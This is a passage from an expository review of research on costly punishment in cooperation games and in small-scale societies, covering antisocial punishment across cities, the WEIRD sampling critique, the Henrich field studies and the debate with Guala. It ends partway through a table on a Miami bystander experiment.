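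Two further results make a causal effect more likely. First, in all but one city, players who received punishment points after giving less than their group's average gave more in the next round, though the increase was significant in only eleven cities. The increase per point was smaller in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.87). This follows from the arithmetic if players learn that contributing more won't protect them. Herrmann and colleagues point out that it could also reflect a difference in how ashamed people feel when others punish them.

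Antisocial punishment also went with lower contributions among groups within the same city, not only across cities such as Boston and Muscat. After accounting for the city and for a group's first-round contributions, each extra point of average antisocial punishment went with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed in rounds two to ten, while each extra point of average punishment for free riding went with about 0.5 more. Some reverse causation is still possible, since a group whose cooperation breaks down for another reason may start punishing indiscriminately. Only an experiment that controlled the punishment itself could rule that out.

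Antisocial punishment alone does not explain why contributions rose more in some cities than in others. Students in Seoul punished contributors more than students in Dnipropetrovsk did, yet contributions rose by 6.8 tokens in Seoul and by 0.3 in Dnipropetrovsk.

### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues compared the students' behaviour with measures of civic norms and the rule of law in their countries. The measure of civic norms comes from the World Values Survey, which asks people how justifiable they find tax evasion, benefit fraud and dodging fares on public transport. A score of 10 means never justified. The countries in the experiment scored between 6.91 and 9.79, almost the full range of the 81 countries with data. The measure of the rule of law combines many indicators of how far people trust and obey the law, including the quality of the police, the courts and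 contract enforcement. Scores ranged from −1.23 to 1.96 in the experiment's countries and from −2.20 to 1.99 worldwide.

Students punished contributors more in countries with weaker civic norms and in countries with a weaker rule of law. Both relationships stayed significant when the researchers put the two measures into the same regression. Punishment of free riders was harsher where civic norms were stronger but had no clear relationship with the rule of law.

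These correlations are weaker evidence than the differences in behaviour. The regressions on antisocial punishment use about 20,000 decisions and treat each group of four as an independent observation, but every group in a country has the same scores for civic norms and the rule of law. Zurich and St. Gallen are both Swiss, so the sixteen cities provide at most fifteen data points for comparing countries. Antisocial punishment also varied with several other measures, including individualism, and fifteen countries are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together.

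Still, other research gives some support to the general direction. According to the review *Punishment*, the psychologists Balliet and Van Lange pooled experiments from 18 societies and found that punishment raised cooperation more in wealthier, high-trust societies, but they also found signs of publication bias towards positive results.

### Urban and rural Russia

If a country's institutions determined how its people punish, different groups within one country would behave much alike. Gächter and Herrmann (2006), in *The Limits of Self-Governance in the Presence of Spite*, compared four groups of Russians, divided by age and by whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The older participants were 30 to 76, averaging 44, and had grown up in the Soviet Union. The younger ones averaged about 20. Most sessions took place in and around Kursk. The villages there were poorly connected to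 the city, and the older villagers knew 43 per cent of the other people in their session.

The game was shorter than in the sixteen cities. Groups of three played one round without punishment and one with it. The researchers varied the order, and participants learned about the second round only after finishing the first. The MPCR was 0.5, and a punishment point again cost 1 token and removed 3. The researchers dropped 40 people who couldn't answer test questions about the rules, which left 566.

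The contributions below come from whichever round a group played first, so each contribution column covers different people. The punishment figures are the average number of tokens one player spent on punishing another, and the last column compares earnings in the two versions of the game.

| Participants | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Spent on someone who gave less | Spent on someone who gave the same or more | Loss of earnings with punishment |
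|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, older | 10.7 | 9.0 | 1.54 | 1.19 | 44.5% |
| Rural, older | 10.5 | 11.5 | 2.26 | 0.79 | 44.6% |
| Urban, younger | 7.4 | 8.8 | 1.51 | 0.59 | 29.2% |
| Rural, younger | 10.1 | 9.8 | 1.53 | 1.08 | 39.7% |

Punishment didn't significantly raise contributions in any of the four groups. Among older city residents it may have lowered them, though that evidence is weak (p = 0.069).

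These figures are fairly consistent with deterrence. Two other players could punish each player, and each point they assigned removed 3 tokens. Among older city residents, someone who gave less than the others could expect to lose only about 2 tokens more than someone who gave the same or more. A player gained half a token by keeping a token instead of contributing it, so the extra penalty offset the gain from keeping about four. Among older villagers, the extra penalty was about 9 tokens, nearly enough to offset the gain from keeping all 20. The comparison is rough because the averages mix small shortfalls with large ones. But contributions were higher with punishment in the two groups where the extra penalty was largest, and lower in the two where it was smallest. With four groups and no significant increases, the match could be a coincidence. The players would also have had to guess the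 pattern of punishment in advance, because they had no earlier rounds to learn from.

People who first played without punishment contributed less when the researchers added it, except in the older rural group, where the change wasn't significant. The fall came mainly from people who had contributed at least the median amount. Contributions also fell when the researchers took punishment away, so people may have given less simply because they were playing a second time. The comparison of first rounds in the table avoids this problem.

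The losses of earnings are large, partly because punishment has no time to pay for itself in a single round. Gächter and Herrmann compare them with a loss of 13.7 per cent in the 2002 Zurich experiment, but the Zurich students played six rounds with punishment and had time to learn what others would punish. The Russian result is clear on the three claims for a game this short. People paid to punish free riders, but contributions didn't rise and earnings fell sharply.

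Confusion doesn't seem to explain the punishment of contributors, since people with a university degree did slightly more of it than students did. The 2006 paper calls this punishment "spiteful". The title of the published version, *The limits of self-governance when cooperators get punished* (2011), describes the behaviour without naming a motive, which is safer because nobody observed the motive.

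The differences within Russia are also a reason for caution about ranking countries. For every token that older villagers spent punishing people who gave less than they did, they spent 0.35 punishing people who gave the same or more. Older city residents spent 0.78, and the Zurich students in 2002 spent 0.23, so the older villagers were closer to the Zurich students than to older Russians in the city. A sample of students from one city can't show this variation.

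### Boston and Beijing

In the public goods game, punishment is an extra stage, so a player can contribute and then punish in the same round. In *Winners don't punish*, a 2008 experiment at Harvard, Dreber, Rand and colleagues made people choose between cooperating and punishing. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2 units in one version and 3 in the other. Defecting gained 1 unit and took 1 from the partner. In the games with punishment, players could instead pay 1 unit to take 4 from the partner.

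The 104 participants came from colleges in the Boston area. After each round, the pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing another, and when their game ended, each player moved on to a new partner. Because both players saw every move, anyone who was punished knew who had done it and could retaliate.

Punishing destroyed 5 units in total. Cooperating added 1 unit to the pair's total in the first version and 2 in the second, and defecting only moved a unit from one player to the other. The average payoff per move therefore follows from how often people chose each option:

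| Partner's benefit from cooperation | Option to punish | Moves that were cooperation | Moves that were punishment | Implied average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 21.2% | – | 0.21 |
| 2 | Yes | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| 3 | No | 43.0% | – | 0.86 |
| 3 | Yes | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

Cooperation more than doubled in the first version, but punishment cancelled the resulting gain in payoff, even though players used it on fewer than one move in twelve. Dreber and colleagues found no significant difference in average payoff in either version. In Boston, then, people paid to punish defectors and cooperation rose, but the claim that the group earns more did not hold.

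The title refers to a different finding, that people who punished more earned less. In the first version, the five highest earners never punished. High earners usually responded to a defection by defecting in return, while low earners more often punished, so the pattern wasn't simply due to punishers meeting more defectors. In one game, a player answered her partner's first defection by punishing four times in a row. The partner kept defecting, and they finished with −10 and −9 units.

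Dreber and colleagues conclude that costly punishment is "maladaptive" in games of cooperation and may have evolved for other purposes, such as dominating weaker people. The result does not require so strong a conclusion. The second-order free-rider problem already implies that punishers earn less than people who leave punishment to others. The highest earners in Boston played among people who might punish defection, and some of the cooperation they profited from may have depended on that threat.

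*Costly punishment does not always increase cooperation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2009) reports on two repeated games in Beijing of the same kind as those in Boston. The option to punish increased cooperation in Boston but not in Beijing. It did not raise earnings in Beijing either, because nothing made up for the units that punishment destroyed. As in Boston, the people who earned most were less likely to punish.

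Other experiments in China fit the Beijing result, but they support it less than they seem to. Pansini, Shi and Wang (2016), in *Women Tend to Defect in a Social Dilemma Game in Southwest China*, used the payoffs of the first Boston version with 240 students in Kunming. The students cooperated on 29 per cent of moves and punished on 13.6 per cent, almost twice the Boston rate. The average move lost about 0.4 units at those rates, so the students would have done better if everyone had always defected. They still cooperated more than Boston students did without punishment (21 per cent of moves), but the experiment had no comparison group without punishment, so it can't show whether punishment raised or lowered cooperation in Kunming. Xuelong Li and colleagues did include a comparison group, in a 50-round experiment where players kept the same neighbours throughout. Hokkaido University's *Is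 punishment as effective as we think?* reports that cooperation again failed to rise when players could punish.

In the sixteen-city experiment, contributions in Chengdu rose from 8.0 to 13.9 tokens when students could punish, and antisocial punishment was about as rare as in Zurich, so the Beijing result doesn't show that punishment fails with Chinese students in general. The Beijing experiment had different students, but it also used a different game. The Chengdu students could contribute and punish in the same round, and nobody knew who had punished them. In the prisoner's dilemma used in Beijing, a player who punished a defection gave up the chance to cooperate that round and exposed herself to retaliation. The option to punish raised cooperation in Boston under both sets of rules, so the rules alone don't explain the Beijing result, and neither does nationality alone. The most likely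 explanation is that the effect of a given rule depends on who plays under it, but confirming that would require running both games in both places.

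## Experiments in small-scale societies and the WEIRD sampling critique

All the players in the sixteen-city experiment were undergraduates, and so were most of those in Zurich, London, Boston and Beijing. Students in Muscat and Boston punish differently, but both groups have spent many years in school, use money every day and often deal with strangers. To find out whether people in general will pay to punish, anthropologists and economists have taken economic games to small-scale societies, which are communities of foragers, herders and farmers who live mostly among people they know and produce much of their own food.

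### Who takes part in experiments

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) named the sampling problem in *The weirdest people in the world?*. They argued that behavioural scientists make claims about human nature based almost entirely on studies of people from Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. Their main figures come from Jeffrey Arnett's analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. Sixty-eight per cent of participants came from the United States, and 96 per cent came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12 per cent of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67 per cent of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. An American undergraduate was over 4,000 times more likely to take part in a study than a random person from outside the West.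 Samples in experimental economics were not much more diverse.

A narrow sample can mislead when behaviour varies between societies and the sample is far from the middle of the human range. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan argued that both conditions hold for WEIRD samples. In research on vision, spatial reasoning, moral judgement and fairness, they found that WEIRD people were often outliers, which would make them one of the worst groups to generalise from. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) describes this outlier claim as the more controversial of the two in their paper. The three psychologists didn't deny that people share a great deal, but they argued that nobody could tell which findings were universal while nearly all the data came from one kind of society.

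The evidence from economic games that WEIRD people are outliers is mixed. Some of it comes from the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with an anonymous partner who has no say. Adults in Missouri gave 47 per cent on average, the highest of 15 populations, and the lowest average was 26 per cent. But American first-year students gave 32 per cent, well inside the range of the other populations. Students are less generous than other Americans, which makes them less unusual by world standards in this game.

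In the ultimatum game, the partner can reject the proposer's offer, which leaves both with nothing. Americans rejected low offers so often that a proposer would have earned most by offering half. The same was true of the Sursurunga, who farm small plots on an island in Papua New Guinea, so heavy punishment of low offers isn't limited to rich countries. The sixteen-city results are a better fit for the claim that WEIRD populations are outliers, since Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham had the least antisocial punishment.

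Online recruitment has since made it easier to find players who aren't students, but not necessarily players outside the West. In the online experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, at least nine in ten participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Research on how children enforce rules has covered a wider range of societies, with one experiment in six societies in 2020 and another in eight in 2022. These experiments suggest that the range of societies has widened mostly in projects designed to compare them, though they are only a few examples from the field.

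### Fifteen populations and two kinds of punishment

The best-known project of this kind predates the WEIRD paper. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, tested 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents. The populations included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Tsimane villagers in Bolivia who farm and forage, Samburu herders in Kenya, fishing communities on the Pacific coast of Colombia, and workers in Accra, the capital of Ghana. Adults in Missouri and students at Emory University in Atlanta took part for comparison.

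The researchers tried hard to keep the procedure the same everywhere. The stake was one day's local wage. Fluent speakers read out the instructions in a local language, after a second translator had checked the translation by putting it back into English. Each player learned the rules alone with an instructor and had to answer at least two test questions correctly in a row. People waiting for their turn couldn't discuss the game.

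In the ultimatum game, the responder decided in advance whether to accept or reject each possible offer, in steps of 10 per cent, so the researchers could see how people would react even to offers that nobody made. Rejecting an offer is second-party punishment, because the punisher is the person who got the bad deal.

The other game measured third-party punishment, meaning punishment by an observer whom the offence did not affect. One player divides a stake with a partner who has no say. The observer has half as much as the stake and can pay 10 per cent of the stake to deduct 30 per cent of it from the divider's share, the same one-to-three ratio as in the standard public goods game. If the stake is 100 dollars and the divider keeps 90, an observer who punishes ends up with 40 dollars instead of 50, and the divider with 60 instead of 90.

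| | Ultimatum game | Third-party game |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Rejected an offer of 10% | Punished a player who gave nothing |
| Share of all players | 56.5% | About two thirds |
| Populations that punished least | Under 15% in five populations | Around 28% among the Tsimane and the Hadza |
| Populations that punished most | Over 60% in four populations | Over 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli (Kenyan farmers) |

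In every population, more people punished as the division became more unequal, from an equal split down to an offer of nothing. In the ultimatum game, this may partly be because rejecting a low offer costs the responder less and the proposer more. Rejecting 10 dollars out of 100 costs the responder 10 and the proposer 90, whereas rejecting 40 costs them 40 and 60. But the same pattern appeared in the third-party game, where the observer pays the same amount to punish whatever the division.

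Populations differed greatly in how much they punished. Henrich and colleagues summarised each responder's choices as a minimum acceptable offer, the lowest offer up to an equal split that the person would accept. Population alone accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in this measure. Adding sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth raised this to 42 per cent, but those six characteristics alone explained only 16 per cent. Differences in wealth or schooling therefore don't explain most of the gap between populations. But roughly two thirds of the variation was among people within the same population, so a population's average is a fairly poor guide to how any one member will behave.

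Populations also differed in how they responded to generosity. In 6 of the 14 non-student populations, people became more likely to reject offers as these rose above half the stake, and in two populations around half or more rejected an offer of the entire stake. This resembles the antisocial punishment in some of the sixteen cities, since both are directed at generous people. But rejecting an offer of the entire stake can't have the same purpose, because it costs the responder a day's wage and costs the proposer nothing. The researchers argue that confusion is an unlikely explanation, and others have reported similar rejections in Russia and China.

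Populations that punished more in the third-party game also gave more in the dictator game, where nobody could punish them. When a population's minimum acceptable offer was 10 points higher, its members gave away 2 to 3 per cent more of the stake, depending on the statistical adjustments. Henrich and colleagues take this correlation as support for the theory that punishment and generosity evolved together. It fits that theory, but data from a dozen or so populations can't show whether punishment or generosity came first, or whether something else produced both.

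These games measure people's willingness to punish. They can't show whether punishment sustains cooperation in a group over time, because each game lasts a single round and nobody can learn from being punished. The results do hint that the threat of punishment may not deter low offers, since average offers usually fell when the dictator game included an observer who could punish. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) leaves the reason open.

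### Do larger communities punish more?

Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2008), in *More 'altruistic' punishment in larger societies*, tried to explain the differences in third-party punishment. People in a small camp can avoid someone with a bad reputation, but people in a large community more often meet strangers whose reputation they don't know, so norms may go unenforced unless observers punish violators. Marlowe and colleagues therefore expected more punishment in larger societies, and compared the 12 populations that had played the third-party game.

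| Population | Main livelihood | People in local group | Minimum acceptable offer (% of stake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 33 | 5.7 |
| Shuar, Ecuador | Small-scale farming | 100 | 19.3 |
| Yasawa, Fiji | Small-scale farming | 104 | 5.0 |
| Sursurunga, Papua New Guinea | Small-scale farming | 215 | 10.3 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Small-scale farming, foraging | 230 | 3.9 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Small-scale farming, foraging | 242 | 30.7 |
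| Isanga, Tanzania | Agriculture | 1,500 | 31.0 |
| Sanquianga, Colombia | Fishing | 1,900 | 23.9 |
| Samburu, Kenya | Herding | 2,000 | 18.9 |
| Maragoli, Kenya | Agriculture | 3,067 | 33.0 |
| Gusii, Kenya | Agriculture | 3,580 | 41.0 |
| Accra, Ghana | Wage work | 2,000,000 | 26.2 |

The rank correlation with the minimum acceptable offer was 0.69 (p = 0.014) for the size of the local group and 0.73 for the size of the whole ethnic group. Size still predicted punishment after the researchers adjusted for region. Accra is a doubtful case, because its players worked in small firms and a city of two million isn't a local group in the same sense as a village. The result holds without it, with a correlation of about 0.72.

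Farming is harder to rule out. The three populations that live mainly by farming, all in East Africa, are among the four that punished most. The Samburu live in communities larger than Isanga village, but they are herders, and they punished much less. Community size could still be the cause, but something else about settled farming societies could produce the same pattern. The Au and the Shuar punished far more than their community size would predict. Marlowe and colleagues suggest that recent warfare made these groups stricter about norms. That may be right, but almost any exception is easy to explain once the results are known.

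The 2010 paper by Henrich and 13 co-authors examined individual players' decisions instead of population averages, and adjusted for income, education, religion and other characteristics. Its statistical model predicts that in a community of 50 people, the most common minimum acceptable offer in both games is zero, meaning the person never punishes. In a community of 5,000, it is half the stake. The link between community size and punishment remained after adjusting for continent and for similarities among people from the same site.

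This strengthens the case for community size, but it isn't a replication, because the 2006, 2008 and 2010 papers all draw on the same round of fieldwork. In the third-party game, Henrich left Accra out of the analysis of community size, and in 8 of the remaining 11 populations all the players came from a single community. Hundreds of individual decisions can't make up for having so few communities to compare. The evidence for stable behaviour within a population is better, because the Au, the Hadza and the Tsimane had also played a version of the ultimatum game in an earlier round of the project, with broadly similar results.

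### Markets and religion

The 2010 paper also tried to explain how much people gave. It measured market integration by the percentage of a household's calories that were bought rather than grown, hunted or fished. The population averages ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100 per cent in Accra and Missouri. It also recorded whether each player belonged to a world religion, which it counted as being Christian or Muslim.

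Players in communities that bought 20 percentage points more of their food offered 2 to 3.4 per cent more of the stake, depending on the game. Members of a world religion offered about 6 per cent more in the dictator game and 10 per cent more in the ultimatum game, but religion made almost no difference in the third-party game. Moving from a community that buys none of its food and follows a local religion to one that buys all of it and follows a world religion predicts a rise in dictator offers of about 23 per cent of the stake, slightly more than the gap between the least and the most generous populations.

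The figure for religion is much less reliable than the one for markets. Eighty-nine per cent of players belonged to a world religion, and most of the others came from a few populations. When the researchers adjusted for continent, the effect of religion on offers disappeared, but the effect of markets remained. Average market integration alone accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in average dictator offers between populations. But even the full models, which included religion and the other characteristics, explained only 8 to 14 per cent of the variation in individual offers.

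Market integration didn't predict punishment in the same way. In the third-party game, people in market-integrated communities punished no more than others. In the ultimatum game, after the researchers controlled for community size, market integration was associated with accepting slightly lower offers. A society can therefore have strong norms of fairness towards strangers even if few people will pay to enforce them.

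### What players think the game is about

All these comparisons depend on people in different places having understood the game in the same way. The researchers used test questions and individual teaching to address simple confusion, and they found no measurable link between how well players understood the rules and what they chose. Yet Marlowe and colleagues concluded that several Hadza players had probably misunderstood the third-party game. Without those players, the Hadza average falls from 5.7 to zero, so none of the others punished anybody.

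The correction strengthens the link with size but undermines the claim that every population punishes unfairness towards others. Marlowe and colleagues conclude that strong reciprocity based on third-party punishment is "not a human universal". The Hadza did reject low offers made to them in the ultimatum game. It is safer to claim that some people in all 15 populations would give up money to punish someone who treated them badly, though in some places only a small minority did.

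Players can also follow the rules and still disagree about what is fair. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, a reply to the WEIRD paper, point out that the games combine free money with an anonymous partner, which never happens in ordinary life. The instructions don't explain whose money it is or whether the partner has any right to it. The Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt in groups, made very generous offers in earlier experiments and may have seen the money as joint property. The Machiguenga of Peru and the Tsimane, who farm on their own, made low offers and may have seen the money as theirs to keep. On this account, all three groups could have the same sense of fairness and apply it to different situations.

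Test questions can't settle this, because they show only whether a player can work out the payments, not whether she thinks the money is hers. Baumard and Sperber propose telling players where the money came from and how they are related to their partner, then checking whether the differences between societies shrink. This would be a good test, because if people in different societies agreed about who owned the money but still rejected different offers, their norms about fairness or punishment would have to differ.

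Anonymity raises a similar problem. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby told *Science*, as the British Psychological Society reported, that anonymous punishment would have been rare or nonexistent in ancestral societies, where everybody knew each other, so natural selection couldn't have adapted people to it. Players may also doubt that their choices are secret. Henrich and his co-authors ran some sessions in which the experimenters couldn't know who had chosen what, and concluded that such doubts were unlikely to explain their main results.

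Henrich's interpretation is close to these objections. He and his co-authors think that cash and anonymity bring out local norms for dealing with people outside lasting relationships, and they warn against reading the results as direct evidence of human nature. If they are right, a Tsimane villager who ignores unfairness between strangers in the game may still punish a neighbour who cheats.

### When the differences appear in childhood

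Studies of children can show whether people in different societies already differ when they first begin to punish, or diverge as they learn local norms. In an experiment by the anthropologist Bailey House and colleagues, children aged 4 to 14 in six societies could give up something of their own to punish selfishness towards somebody else. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) reports that this behaviour developed similarly in all six societies and was influenced by social norms. By the age of 9 or 10, children in four of the societies were reliably punishing selfish choices more than other choices. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* reports that differences between societies in how much children share start to grow at about the same age, between 7 and 10. This fits the idea that children learn how much to share and punish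 from the people around them, although the similar timing across societies suggests a common capacity for learning it.

Younger children already enforce rules when they give up nothing by doing so. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) tested 376 children aged 5 to 8 in eight societies. Three groups lived in cities (Leipzig in Germany, La Plata in Argentina and Pune in India) and five in rural areas of Africa and South America. The children learned to sort blocks either by colour or by shape. Each then watched a child who had learned the same rule play the game. Later the researchers paired children who did not know they had learned different rules, and one child in each pair watched the other play.

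Observers stepped in about three and a half times as often when the player seemed to be breaking the rule. This difference appeared in all eight societies, though it was less certain in Leipzig. Leipzig children intervened least, and children of the Haiǁom, a Namibian people who until recently lived as nomadic hunter-gatherers, intervened most. The researchers had expected the opposite, partly because of the adult results on community size. If anything, children intervened slightly less often in larger communities.

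The two results may be compatible. The adults had to give up a fifth of their money to punish an anonymous stranger for being selfish, while the children only had to speak up or move a block when another child sorted it wrongly. Life in a small community may make people less willing to pay to punish strangers without making them more tolerant of rule-breaking.

Children in the five rural societies mostly objected with commands such as "don't do it", while city children mentioned the rule about as often as they gave commands. Kanngiesser and colleagues could also check whether the objections worked, which the adult games didn't allow. Only 20 of the 188 players switched to the observer's rule. They had faced 22 interventions on average, compared with 9 for those who didn't switch.

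## Whether people punish this way outside experiments

In nearly all of these games, adults could punish only by giving up money to reduce somebody else's. People rarely have that option outside an experiment, but they can complain to the offender, gossip about him, avoid him or hit him, which the games don't allow. The students in Boston who paid to punish might not do so in everyday life.

The philosopher Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, distinguishes two readings of the experiments. On the narrow reading, a punishment game measures attitudes, because what players will pay to punish a free rider indicates how much they mind free riding. On the wide reading, the game reproduces the mechanism that sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. Guala accepts the narrow reading but argues that supporters of strong reciprocity often treat evidence for it as evidence for the wide one, which needs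 support from the field.

Running the games in villages in Kenya or Papua New Guinea doesn't show whether people punish this way in ordinary life, because the experimenter still sets the rules. In a natural field experiment, researchers would change one thing in people's normal surroundings, ideally without their knowing, and leave them free to respond as they usually would. Guala knew of no such experiment on costly punishment, so he turned to anthropology and history.

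### What punishing costs the punisher

Guala distinguishes the absolute cost of punishment, which is the fee the punisher pays, from its relative cost, which is how far she falls behind group members who did not punish. In the example of one free rider among three contributors, the contributor who paid 4 tokens to punish the free rider gained 4 tokens overall once he contributed fully, so self-interest could explain her choice. But she was still 4 tokens behind the other two contributors. If all three split the fee, none of them falls behind the others.

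Guala contrasts strong reciprocity with weak reciprocity, in which people stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. This protects them as well as hurting the cheat, so self-interest can sustain it in a small group where people expect to deal with each other for a long time and know how the others have behaved. Most small-scale societies meet those conditions, so evidence that their members cooperate doesn't favour strong reciprocity unless it also shows that punishers bear a cost.

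The anthropologist Polly Wiessner looked for such costs among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana, who traditionally lived by foraging. She estimated that 8 per cent of the 171 episodes of punishment in her sample, or about 14, had bad consequences for the punisher. None of those concerned sharing or economic free riding. Physical confrontation occurred in 2 per cent of episodes and never caused serious injury. Wiessner took her results as cautious support for strong reciprocity, but Guala puts the material cost to punishers at or near zero. They disagree partly because Wiessner counted broken relationships and the loss of a group member as costs and Guala doesn't. His definition of cost seems too strict for people who depend on each other for food.

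One of Guala's cases comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Mbuti, who hunt with nets in the forests of central Congo. A man named Cephu secretly set his net in front of everyone else's and killed the first animal that fled. The other hunters mocked him and called a meeting, where one of them suggested that he leave if he thought himself too important to be their equal. Cephu, whose band was too small to hunt alone, apologised. The others searched his family's huts and took the meat, though somebody later brought him food.

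Cephu lost something material, but no single person bore the burden of punishing him, and nobody destroyed the meat. If the 3 tokens that a punishment point takes from its target went to the other members, the group would lose only the 1 token the punisher spends. The group would then break even if each point led to about 1.7 extra contributed tokens, instead of 6.7. Punishment in most laboratory games is therefore more wasteful than Cephu's was.

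Guala concludes that there is no ethnographic evidence that small egalitarian societies sustain economic cooperation through costly punishment. People in these societies do kill and injure each other, but mostly over sex, and this violence tends to split groups. When someone in a Hadza camp is lazy or stingy, the others usually move away. He concedes that the record contains few measurements of what punishment costs, so he can't rule out the theory that costly punishment sustains cooperation.

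### Replies to Guala

Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd, Sarah Mathew and Peter Richerson replied that Guala's standard for costly punishment was too strict. In their view, punishment is costly whenever the punisher loses even slightly more than she personally gains from it, and people may share the work. They agree that the more costly forms of punishment are usually collective. In a model that Boyd and others published in 2010, people signal that they are willing to punish, then do so only if enough others signal too.

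In some reported cases, punishers ran large risks. Among the Aranda, foragers in central Australia, elders decided when a wrongdoer should die and sent young men to kill him. In two recorded cases, relatives thought the execution was unjustified and killed the young men.

Executions of this kind show that some punishers bear heavy costs, but people are seldom executed for free riding. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm coded reports on 50 foraging societies and found capital punishment in 24 of them. Eleven societies executed people for malicious sorcery and five for repeated murder. Only one did so for cheating over shared meat, and one for theft. Boehm warns that the record is incomplete because colonial governments treated executions as murder, which gave people a reason to hide them. In six of the ten societies he examined more closely, the group had a close relative of the offender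 do the killing because other relatives were then less likely to take revenge.

Bowles and his co-authors also cite two studies in which people behaved in the field much as they had in experiments. Brazilian shrimp fishers who contributed more in a public goods game also cut larger holes in their traps, which lets young shrimp escape and preserves the stock for everyone. Among 49 groups of Ethiopian herders managing shared forest, those with more conditional cooperators planted more trees. These results are good evidence that contributions in the laboratory predict cooperation outside it. Neither study compares people's willingness to pay for punishment in a game with how they punish in the field, which is the link Guala questions.

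The economist Marco Casari argues that people outside the laboratory can choose among many responses, so they may rarely use costly punishment because they have better options. People also seldom need to carry out a threat that everyone believes. Costly punishment could therefore be important even if it is rarely observed. But this defence makes the wide reading hard to test, because both frequent and rare punishment would fit it. A decisive test would compare similar communities with and without the possibility of punishment, which ethnographers can't arrange.

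Guala thinks the remaining disagreement about small costs matters little in practice. Weak reciprocity and a theory of low-cost punishment both imply that anyone designing an institution should keep the cost to punishers low, give people reason to expect a long relationship and let information circulate.

### Turkana warriors and Mentawai villagers

The strongest field evidence for punishment comes from the Turkana, nomadic herders in Kenya with no central political authority. Turkana men raid neighbouring peoples for livestock. In a stealth raid, a few men look for poorly guarded animals and gain an average of 3 cows each. A force raid brings together an average of 315 warriors from many settlements. Each gains about 11 cows but has a 1 per cent chance of being killed. Each warrior would be safer if he hung back and let the others fight, so the raiding party faces a public goods problem.

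Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied a representative sample of 88 recent raids. According to the *Supporting Information*, Mathew spent nine and a half months in the field between 2008 and 2010. She recruited nomadic men in a town near the ethnic border because raids made it too dangerous to work in the surrounding settlements. When a warrior deserts or shows cowardice, the community judges whether he did wrong. Men of his own age group may then criticise him, fine him or beat him as a group.

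Critics objected that these punishers may be protecting themselves, because a coward endangers the men who fight beside him. Bowles and his co-authors maintain that the age-mates who beat offenders are not the people the offence harmed, and that punishing takes time and effort and may lose them friends. Either way, the Turkana evidence shows that people can organise punishment among hundreds of warriors without a state. It is weaker evidence that raids would collapse without punishment, because Mathew and Boyd had no comparable raids by Turkana who didn't punish cowards. The punishment is also collective, so it is more like the sanction against Cephu than like one student in Zurich fining another.

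The Turkana may also have a partial answer to the second-order free-rider problem. In *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, Mathew (2017) described imaginary cases to Turkana participants, who wanted people punished for failing to sanction an offender and also for sanctioning irresponsibly. Earlier laboratory experiments had not found people punishing non-punishers. Because Mathew's participants were responding to imaginary cases, the result is stronger evidence of a norm than of a practice. Even so, disapproval of irresponsible punishers could restrain the kind of antisocial punishment that undermined cooperation in Athens and Muscat.

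Systematic records of punishment in small-scale societies are scarce. The 2023 comparative paper *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* describes two sets of cases with partly different results. Singh and Garfield analysed 444 verified offences among the Mentawai, who cultivate gardens in Indonesia, and found no evidence that third parties punished offenders. Victims and other aggrieved people were more likely to demand a penalty, while outsiders often mediated. Wiessner analysed 333 customary court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea and found that third parties often played important roles, mainly to restore relationships.

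The type of offence may explain some of the difference between the Turkana and the Mentawai. A person who loses a pig to a thief has a reason to pursue the claim herself. A warrior who hangs back harms the whole raiding party a little, so no single victim has as strong a reason to act. If this explanation is right, the wider community should punish offences against a shared good more often than offences against one person. With so few societies to compare, this remains a guess.

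Another commentator on Guala, Nicolas Baumard, argues that people punish to restore fairness between offender and victim, which fits the Enga courts. A penalty meant to deter should be larger when the offence is hard to detect. In the standard game, a 12-token fine removes the gain from complete free riding if the others always catch it, but the fine has to be 24 tokens if they catch it only half the time. Baumard cites experiments in which people set penalties according to the harm and the offender's intentions, and ignored the chance of detection. A community can therefore punish in a way its members consider just without deterring anyone.

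### Bystanders in the laboratory

The Mentawai result differs from that of the third-party game, where about two thirds of observers paid to punish someone who gave nothing. In *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013) argue that the usual version of this game exaggerates how readily bystanders punish.

They have five criticisms. Observers can only punish or do nothing, so every mistake counts as punishment. The victim also learns what the observer did, which gives the observer a reputation to protect. Observers usually state in advance how they would respond to divisions of varying unfairness, which suggests to them that they should vary their answers. They must also predict their own feelings, which people often get wrong. Finally, researchers who ask about anger without adjusting for envy may mistake envy for anger.

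Pedersen and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid these problems, using 315 students at the University of Miami. Each student sat alone at a computer and believed the other two players were real, although a program made their decisions. All three started with 5 dollars. In the first round, one player, the taker, took either 4 dollars or nothing from another, and the student was either the possible victim or a bystander. In the second round, the student received a new 5 dollars and could give money to the taker, leave him alone, or pay to remove some of his money. Removing 4 dollars cost 1 dollar, and no third player was watching.

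| After an unfair first round | Bystanders | Victims |
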